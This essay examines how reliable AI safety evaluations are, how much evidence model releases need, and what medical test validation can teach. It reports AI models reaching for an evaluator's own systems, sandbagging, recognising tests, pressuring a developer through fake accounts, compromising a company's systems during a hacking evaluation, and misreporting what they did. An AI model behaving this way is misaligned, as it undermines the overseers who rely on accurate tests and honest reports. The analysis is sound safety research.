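### Letting software do the grading

Because human grading is slow, developers often have an AI model grade the answers. In the human study behind VERA-MH, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), agreement among four AI judges was 0.78, and each judge's agreement with itself across five runs was between 0.92 and 0.98. When GPT-4o disagreed with the clinicians, it was most often because it rated a conversation they considered best practice as having a high potential for harm. In a screening test, overestimating harm is better than missing it.

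The result doesn't seem to hold for every rubric. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found poor reliability when AI judges scored answers for safety and relevance, with absolute agreement of 0.12 to 0.28.

AI judges can also miss the cases that matter. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) gave an AI judge a description of the right behaviour and had it grade 54 outputs. The judge matched Reynolds's own labels 67% to 98% of the time, depending on the question, but it matched none of the risk labels on the outputs Reynolds had marked as risky. An AI judge can therefore agree well with a human overall and still have a sensitivity of zero. The pilot had only 18 test items and one human labeller, so it can't show how often AI judges fail like this.

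Fixed rules grade consistently but can accept wrong answers. A program that searches for the word "Paris" always gives the same answer the same mark, but Caban points out that it will also accept "Paris is not the capital". In one comparison Caban cites, a keyword grader's agreement with human graders was 0.049, barely above chance. The best AI judge agreed with the humans at 0.567, and the two humans agreed with each other at 0.835.

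### Leaked questions and held-back ability

Benchmark questions often end up on the public internet, and developers may then train new models on text that includes them. Reynolds cites researchers who replaced a public benchmark's questions with independently written ones and found that the public scores had overstated what models could do.

How a leaked test affects safety depends on what it measures. If the answers to a biology exam leak, a model looks more capable than it is, and the developer may add safeguards it didn't need. If a test of good behaviour leaks, the model looks safer than it is, because it has been trained on the answers the examiners want. Developers can prevent leaks by keeping their questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them. The benchmark containing the airline tasks was public, which let researchers discover that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of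 them.

A test of dangerous ability also has to get the model's best effort. Breathing tests have the same problem, because they give a low reading if the patient doesn't blow hard. Doctors ask for several blows and check that the best ones match, since most people find it difficult to fake the same weak result twice. This check might not work on a model, which could fake consistent results more easily. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists among the limitations the chance that they have more hidden capability than it believes.

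Perhaps more often, a model scores below its ability because the tester lacks the time or the right tools. A developer could check for this by giving a second team more of both and seeing how much higher the model scores. If several teams get about the same top score, a low score is more believable. If the second team gets a much higher score than the first, the original score reflected the testers' limits more than the model's.

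Some models will also cheat to pass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, accidentally made one hacking test impossible to solve. According to UK AISI, the model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A score sheet would have recorded a failed task, but the transcript showed far more about what the model could do and what it would try.

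AISI uses an automated monitor to count cheating attempts. Staff estimated how much the monitor misses by checking it against cheating they had found by hand, and the institute therefore presents its counts as lower bounds. A biomarker reviewer would expect this kind of check, which is ordinary analytical validation.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

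### What the benchmarks leave out

A perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure, and reviewers have found it weak in many safety benchmarks.

The largest of these reviews, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026), examined 210 benchmarks. It found that 170 of them (81%) tested only for known risks in predetermined ways, such as with a fixed list of harmful requests. Only two looked for dangers that nobody had anticipated. For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main result was a pass rate, which counts a rude joke and a recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

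A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

> estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

One paper adjusts a model's failure rates for how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations. It applies this correction to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model that refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These rates look fairly similar, but self-harm made up 0.05% of real conversations in the paper's data and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each failure rate by the matching share gives about one harmful answer about self-harm per 90,000 conversations and one involving sexual content per 110. (The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, about one in 830, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) The correction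 still leaves out severity, and a single harmful answer about self-harm could easily be worse than hundreds involving sexual content.

The gaps are largest for the dangers that worry regulators most. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Almost 62% of the relevant coverage went to a model's tendency to make things up, while evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage. Every signatory to the EU's code must assess loss of control as one of four required risks, but developers can't rely on public benchmarks to assess it.

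Many developers of AI evaluations apparently don't try to validate them strictly. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (November 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. The participants from industry said they do not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions and instead rely on red-teaming, records of how people use the product, and user feedback. One participant suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations. Another had released a benchmark and never learned whether anyone used it.

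The researchers conducted only five interviews and found participants partly through their own contacts. The participants' benchmarks dealt with topics such as bias and mental health, not weapons. Still, the interviews suggest that criticism of public benchmarks may not address the internal tests companies use to decide releases. Those tests might be much better, but outsiders have little way of knowing because companies seldom share them.

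One participant had worked with psychiatrists who struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and described using training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Others thought the disagreement was real and that a benchmark should preserve it. Preserving it may be right for stereotypes, which people in different countries see differently, but is harder to accept for a release decision, where someone eventually has to choose a single cutoff.

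### Linking a score to harm

The nearest equivalent to clinical validation for a test of biological knowledge is a controlled study of whether a model helps people do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial with novices, but the results were inconclusive.

Their trial was large by the standards of AI research but too small for the question. Only five of the 76 people without AI finished the core tasks, a rate of 6.6%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the number of people needed in each arm is about:

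> n = 16 × average rate × (1 − average rate) / difference²

That comes to roughly 330 people per arm, or 660 in all, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. With an easier task, where 30% of people succeeded without AI and 60% with it, 44 per arm would be enough. But a model that helps people through one easy step may not get them through the whole process, so the smaller study would not show whether it can.

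Even a perfect trial would measure only how much one set of models helped one group of people, which is not enough to validate the benchmark. To show that models with higher benchmark scores help people more in practice, researchers would need trials of several models with different scores, just as validating a surrogate endpoint requires trials of several drugs. Testing ten models with 660 people in each trial would require 6,600 volunteers.

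The models would also be out of date before the researchers finished, as those in Hong's trial already are. Biomarker researchers rarely have this problem. A kidney works the same way now as it did ten years ago, so a study that follows patients for a decade is still useful when it ends. An AI company may replace its model several times before a single trial is finished, and nobody knows how far evidence about the old model applies to the new one.

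The CAST investigators could count deaths, but AI developers can't compare test scores with the worst outcomes, such as AI-assisted pandemics, because none has occurred. If developers released 50 models with reassuring scores and none caused a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe per release could still be as high as 6% (with 95% confidence, assuming the releases were independent). That record also wouldn't show that the tests had worked, because perhaps none of the 50 models was dangerous.

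Developers can partly validate a test for rare disasters by checking whether it predicts smaller harms. For example, they can compare how often a model deceives users in tests and in ordinary use. A test that fails to predict common misbehaviour deserves less trust on rare disasters. Success is less informative, because a model that behaves well in thousands of ordinary conversations may act differently when it has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

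### When the model recognises the test

A model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response, a problem that hardly arises with biomarkers. Blood pressure often rises when a doctor measures it, but the patient isn't trying to pass, and a monitor worn at home will show the usual level.

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

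The 96% is like a sensitivity reported without a specificity. It doesn't show that the model can reliably tell a test from real use, because that also depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary work. If it does so 90% of the time, its suspicion hardly distinguishes the two. If the rate is only 5%, the model could behave well whenever it was suspicious and still act freely almost all the time after release. The 96% also does not mean that the model misbehaved, or that it would have done so if it had felt unobserved. The other 4% of cases aren't a clean comparison, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

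The figure does show that AISI had almost no test results free of suspicion. Suspicion could make a test much less sensitive. Suppose, for illustration, that a test reveals a misaligned model's bad behaviour in 90% of cases when the model suspects nothing, but in only 20% when it suspects a test. With suspicion in 96% of cases, the test would reveal the behaviour in about 23%. A developer that measured the test's sensitivity on older, less suspicious models would still think it was 90%.

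Suspicion that a scenario is a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that takes the scenario for a game may do something it would never do to a real person.

AISI and Anthropic have already disagreed over how to interpret such results. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both organisations found it the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They differ on why newer models did better. The improvement would be good news if it came from better training, but a reason for more concern if the models had merely become better at noticing tests, and the scores alone can't show which it was.

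Sometimes testers have declined to draw a conclusion. Ivanov noted on the forum LessWrong that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited the model's awareness of being tested as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo was right to report an inconclusive result, as a laboratory would with a spoiled blood sample.

To check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, researchers can make tests more realistic or watch how it behaves in real use. They can also use steering, which alters the model's internal activity, to suppress the suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) says that testers used steering on Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this themselves. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from that access, but the argument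 is sound, because someone who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether it would behave the same way without the suspicion.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in February's international safety report that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. AISI's figure suggests the warning has since become more pressing.

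### METR checks a claim of low risk

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". It argued that its models probably had little hidden ability, that its training was unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment, that its alignment tests had found none, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. It acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

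In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

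In terms of the earlier calculation, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because the chance of danger was low before any test, and the tests added little. A reviewer could reasonably accept a release on that basis. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and METR had the least confidence in the tests that would have to replace it.

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

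METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Even with the extra access, much of what Anthropic had redacted could support several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so nobody else can check METR's interpretation.

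Both reviews distinguish whether the risk is low from whether the company's evidence proves it. Release decisions tend to combine these two judgements. If an FDA reviewer thought a biomarker was probably fine but the application didn't show it, they would normally ask for more data.

### The evidence for each criterion

These grades are for evaluations that support the release of a highly capable model. They are judgements based on the public evidence, and a developer may have better unpublished evidence.

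| Criterion | Present evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A grader gives the same answer the same mark each time | Strong | Fixed rules always do, and AI judges agreed with themselves at 0.92 to 0.98 |
| The model gives the same answer each time | Partial | Answers varied on up to 21% of questions, though more runs would help |
| Different graders agree | Partial | Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.77, and was best with a structured rubric |
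| The result holds with other tools and settings | Partial | Web search changed accuracy by up to 8 points, and simulated customers changed success rates by up to 9 |
| The questions have not leaked | Partial | Fresh questions can reveal inflated scores, but outsiders can't check secret tests |
| Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | Partial | Testers use strong tools and remove refusals, but scores remain lower bounds |
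| The tasks cover the danger | Partial | Most public benchmarks test known risks, and key loss-of-control abilities have no coverage |
| The score predicts how much a model helps people | Partial | A trial with 153 novices was too small to settle whether AI helped |
| A low score predicts that no catastrophe will follow | Absent | There are no outcomes to compare with the scores |
| Evidence about one model applies to the next | Absent | Developers replace models before follow-up studies finish |
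| The model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Partial | Testers can suppress suspicion, but AISI and Anthropic still disagree about why newer models behave better |

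## Whether release decisions need stricter validation than screening

Most current AI evaluations would probably fail strict validation. If every release required evaluations that had passed it, developers might hold models back for months or restrict them indefinitely. Anyone who wants a stricter standard for release than for screening therefore has to explain what it would achieve.

### How sure is sure enough?

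Philosophers have argued about a general version of this problem since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) reasoned that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

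Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements even when they are only deciding whether to accept a claim. This was unwelcome because philosophers had tried to keep everything except reason and evidence out of the justification of scientific claims, as Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*.

In 2000, Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the handling of data. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists had disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms but miss fewer cancers. Someone grading an AI model's half-useful answer about a virus has to make the same kind of choice.

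Applied to AI, the argument supports a higher standard for release than for screening. The same score may be used to flag a model for a closer look or to declare it safe to release, but wrongly declaring it safe can kill people.

### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave whoever makes a decision to weigh the consequences. One of his examples was the polio vaccine. On his view, people can vaccinate a child without accepting as certain that the vaccine contains no active virus, as long as they think contamination is improbable enough given what the child stands to gain.

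Suppose testers report a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Managers can use this estimate for different decisions without the testers deciding whether 2% counts as "safe". One manager should order a week of specialist testing if missing the danger would be more than 49 times as bad as wasting the week, assuming the specialists would find the danger. Another should release the model without safeguards only if releasing a dangerous model that way would be at most 49 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one.

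Jeffrey's approach might seem to make separate validation standards unnecessary. A poorly validated test would barely change the probability of danger, and a decision-maker facing a possible catastrophe would see that the change was too small to act on.

But someone has to decide, before there is a result, how much validation to do. Whether to try a test on seven known-dangerous models or 415 depends on what people will use the test for. A developer that follows Jeffrey's advice still has reason to validate a release test more thoroughly than a screening test.

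Rudner had also anticipated the suggestion that scientists report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a claim about how strong the evidence is. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. That may be right in principle, but testers who think the chance of danger is between 0.5% and 10% still have to decide what to put in their report.

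In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele's reasons include the form in which advisers must communicate results and the difference between private and public decisions. A parent can act on a private hunch about a vaccine, but an official usually needs a number or category that other people can use, and someone must choose it.

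Jeffrey's division of labour is also hard to find in AI companies, where the testers often work for the people who decide on the release. Developers should still follow part of his advice and report the estimated chance of danger, its range and the borderline judgements behind it. Such a report is much more useful than one that only gives a pass, though it doesn't make a weak test any stronger.

### False reassurance and the incentive to pass

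In 1937, an American drug company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine, mainly for children with strep throat. It passed, and the company shipped 633 crates. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, nobody tested the medicine for toxicity until patients had died. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

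The tests were probably fine for deciding whether children would swallow the medicine, but the company relied on them to sell it.

A falsely reassuring result can be worse than no result, because people give up other precautions. Suppose a developer would offer a model to 1,000 vetted customers without testing its hacking ability, but would open it to everyone after a low score on a hacking test. If the test missed a real danger, many more potential attackers would have the model than if the developer had not run the test. A mistaken low score does less harm at screening, provided the other checks still happen.

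People also have a stronger reason to game a test that decides a release. A developer gains little by manipulating a test it uses only to track progress. But when millions of dollars depend on the result, the developer's staff may stop looking for dangerous abilities a little sooner, or keep adjusting the model until it passes.

Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models, and a developer runs it on five dangerous versions of a model in turn. If the results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one version passes, even if the developer is honest. Retraining after a failure may make the model safer, or it may only teach the model to pass the test. A test used for release should therefore have a limit on attempts, a public count of them, and some tasks that the people training the model never see.

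In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could give a company near it a stronger incentive to score low on the test used to measure capability.

### Problems with a simple ladder

These arguments seem to support light validation for screening, more for triggering safeguards, and the most for release, but this approach has several problems.

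**Harm can come before release.** In 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A low score that leads staff to test a model in a weaker sandbox (an isolated computing environment) can therefore be as dangerous as one that leads them to release it.

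This is a good reason not to grade tests by stage, but they should still be graded. The proof a test needs should depend on what people will do after they see its result, including which checks they will skip, much as the FDA's two ratings do. OpenAI already varies its precautions by circumstance. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse for public release. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at the company, said that its requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Requirements for the tests that determine the level of risk should vary in the same way.

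**A strict rule may exclude all the evidence.** No test for novel weapons has a record of catching hundreds of dangerous models. If only strictly validated tests counted, a chief executive would have to decide whether to release a model by instinct or under pressure from the sales team. Weak tests have some value. For example, a negative result from a test with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity halves the odds that a model is dangerous.

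A standard can limit how much weight people give a result without forbidding them to consider it. A developer could use a weak test to lower its estimate of risk, then add safeguards because the estimate was still too high. But a company could also collect many weak results and claim that together they are strong evidence, so someone has to state in advance what the evidence as a whole must show.

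**Validation may take longer than the time between model releases.** *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed that month by GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and had been preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. An eight-week laboratory trial that began at GPT-6 Astra's launch would have ended after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release.

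Developers can avoid part of this problem by validating the testing method instead of starting again with each model. Medical laboratories often check that an assay still works by running a known positive sample alongside patients' samples. AI developers could do the same with a model already known to be dangerous. For hacking, OpenAI could now use Astra, the first model it judged to have crossed its Critical threshold. One case can't establish a test's sensitivity, but a hacking test that fails to flag Astra is not good enough. If even this takes too long, the developer can start with a smaller release, which needs less proof.

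**Several weak tests may work better than one strict test.** Suppose three tests each catch 70% of dangerous models, and a developer acts if any of them flags a model. If their errors are independent, the three tests together catch about 97%. Using them could be cheaper than building one test with 97% sensitivity, and they could be harder to game.

But the tests may share a weakness. If one dangerous model in ten recognises all three tests and behaves well in each, the combined figure falls to about 88%. False alarms also add up. If each test has a specificity of 90%, the set has a specificity of only 73%. Using many tests therefore doesn't remove the need for validation, which should cover the whole set as people will use it, including the rule for combining the results.

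### Showing danger is easier than showing safety

One success can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but repeated failures can't completely prove that it lacks one, since a better-equipped team might succeed. Setting one validation standard per stage doesn't account for this difference.

A working break-in is much harder to dispute as evidence of hacking ability than a benchmark score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how experts tested the model Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

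A high score is weaker evidence than an actual break-in. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

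Testers may prove that a model is dangerous, prove that it is safe, or find that they cannot rule out danger. The third finding describes the state of the evidence and can be true of a harmless model. Whether it should trigger a response depends on how easily the developer can take precautions.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI reported that it announced this the next day, paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) added that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

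OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, and many research tasks were still paused in mid-August. But waiting for proof before taking these precautions would have meant running a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. Preliminary tests were enough to justify the precautions, though they couldn't have justified calling Astra safe.

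OpenAI continued some work on Astra. Its 2025 framework called for halting development of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached Critical, so the framework did not yet require a halt. A developer could exploit this by leaving a model at "cannot rule out" for months, but OpenAI settled the question within four weeks.

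On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The second claim needed more proof than the first. If OpenAI was wrong about Astra's abilities, it had restricted the model needlessly, but if it was wrong about the safeguards, it could have released a model that was very good at hacking with too little protection against misuse.

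The published evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but not conclusive. When tested with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also used classifiers and account monitoring to catch such people, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company's case depended on how well all these layers worked together, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

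OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, which was a large improvement, but if there were 100 tests, a true rate of up to 3% would still be plausible. OpenAI had also focused Astra's training on respecting security restrictions, so it needed to show that Astra would respect them in situations unlike these tests.

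Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

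This decision needed fairly modest evidence, because OpenAI only had to show that the new model behaved worse than the previous one under similar conditions, not how often either would misbehave in use. A bad result is also more credible than a good one, since a model that detects a test may behave better during it. If the tests were wrong, OpenAI gave up an October launch and its customers went without a model that was better at writing and at finishing long tasks alone.

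| OpenAI's finding | What OpenAI used it for | Cost if the finding was wrong | Proof needed for that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Tighter security and paused work | Wasted time and computing power | A credible sign of danger |
| Astra is Critical | Requiring stronger safeguards | Needless restrictions | Working attacks on new targets |
| Astra's safeguards are good enough | Release | Serious cyberattacks | Strong evidence that the combined safeguards hold against determined attackers and the model itself |
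| GPT-6.1 Astra behaves worse than its predecessor | Cancelling a release | A lost product | A repeatable difference between the two models |

The last column is a judgement about each use, not a standard that OpenAI has published. *Path to Astra* gives test results but not the scores the safeguards had to reach, though OpenAI promised more detail in the model's system card.

### Who has to prove it?

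When the evidence shows neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, the release decision depends on the default. The developer either may release the model until someone shows that it is dangerous, or must wait until it can show that the model is safe enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in effect uses both defaults. A model with low scores can go ahead unless there is other evidence of danger, but once a model crosses a threshold, the advisory group must be confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk before it recommends release. With Astra, "cannot rule out" was enough to start shifting the burden of proof. This arrangement is sensible except for dangerous models that the automated tests miss.

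There are good reasons to make the developer carry the burden once there is a credible sign of danger. The developer has the model and most of the evidence, can pay for more tests, and profits from the release, while strangers may suffer the harm. Safety-critical industries already use "safety cases", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI went some way towards this on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as an aspiration.

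A developer can be asked to show that the remaining odds of danger are below a stated level, for stated users and with stated safeguards. The objection that a developer could never meet the burden of proof, because nobody can prove a negative, applies only if the standard is zero risk.

Delaying a release can also harm people. Astra can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and OpenAI acknowledged that its extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate security work. If a rival released a similar model without safeguards, holding back would also protect fewer people. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements in that situation, but only if it confirms the rival's release, publicly acknowledges the change, avoids a meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Without conditions like these, each company could use the others' releases to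 justify lowering its own standard.

The evidence required should probably also depend on how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before testing. Demanding a full safety case for a small model makes little sense when it is weaker than dozens already in use.

### Limiting reliance to what the evidence supports

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes tying the burden of proof to what people may do with a result. An institution that uses AI to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, would prepare a "Validity Case" stating the exact claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim, and where the claim stops applying. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions.

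In one example, an employer has a system that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. The employer reads a short predicted stay as a sign of laziness and rejects the applicant, despite having no evidence about diligence. AI developers can make a similar leap when they conclude that a model is safe to release because it refused the requests on their list.

Mukundan and colleagues base their argument partly on dignity and privacy, which concern the people an institution judges and give little guidance on judging a model. But two of their rules would work well for models.

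A benefit should count only to the extent that the evidence supports the inference it depends on. Before CAST, cardiologists counted lives saved as a benefit of the heart drugs, though nobody had shown that the drugs would save lives. A developer that argues for wide access because its monitoring will catch attackers should likewise have to show that the monitoring catches them.

The other rule is that if the evidence supports only a range of values, regulators should ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. Suppose a developer thinks the chance that a model is dangerous is between 10% and 50%, and its test has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A negative result divides the odds of danger by 16, leaving them between 1 to 144 and 1 to 16. If the developer can accept odds of at most 1 to 20, release without safeguards is justified at the low end but not at the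 high end. The developer should add safeguards, improve the test or find a good reason to rule out the higher estimates.

The rule could become too strict if people widen the range to include every imaginable value. Someone has to decide which estimates are credible, and that decision can be as contentious as the decision whether to release.

### Approval by a government

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator agrees that experiments show it is safe. *Certified Safe* proposes this for AI models whose training computation exceeds a high threshold, with a process based mostly on US aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator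 would check them before setting the conditions of release.

This would settle who bears the burden of proof, and both sides would know the requirements before seeing the final results. But *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among the plan's main challenges. A regulator without a good test for a danger could block harmless models, or it could approve dangerous ones based on a bad test and give false reassurance official backing.

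The time allowed for review also matters. After the 1937 poisonings, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. If reviewers were still unsure when the time ran out, the company could sell it. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a different plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power to block puts less of the burden on developers than a requirement for approval, because work continues if the government hesitates. The waiting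 period would leave enough time for serious red-teaming but barely enough for an eight-week laboratory trial, not counting recruitment and analysis.

Governments can also intervene without a general system. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that, because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A restriction like this lowers the stakes of a mistaken test result, since fewer people can misuse the model. But the next developer can't tell from a request about one model what evidence it will need.

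### The rules each position would write

| Position | Screening | Triggering safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ladder | Use any repeatable test | Use a test that agrees with experts' findings | Use a test that has caught nearly all of many known-dangerous models |
| Jeffrey's division of labour | Testers report the chance of danger, and managers decide whether to look closer | Managers add safeguards if that chance makes them worth the cost | Leaders release the model if the chance is low enough for the harm at stake |
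| Grading by what a result permits | Flag a model on weak evidence, but end the inquiry only on evidence good enough for release | Add safeguards on a credible sign of danger, and remove them only on strong evidence of safety | Release only on strong evidence of safety under the planned conditions |
| Validity Case, extended to AI models | Use the score to choose models for study and for nothing else | Match the safeguards to the danger the evidence supports | Allow only the access that the evidence supports, and narrow it if the evidence fails |
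| Government approval | The law defines which models need approval | The regulator sets requirements during training, and the developer plans the experiments | No release until the regulator accepts the results |

All five positions would have let OpenAI withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would differ on releasing it in September. The simple ladder would have required OpenAI to wait, because Astra was the only model it had judged Critical, so no test could have a long record of catching such models. Someone who followed Jeffrey would have asked for OpenAI's estimate of the remaining risk, which *Path to Astra* does not give. Either grading by what a result permits or a Validity Case could have supported giving the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, while requiring better evidence about the combined safeguards before anyone else got them. Under government approval, the answer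 would have depended on requirements that no regulator had yet written.
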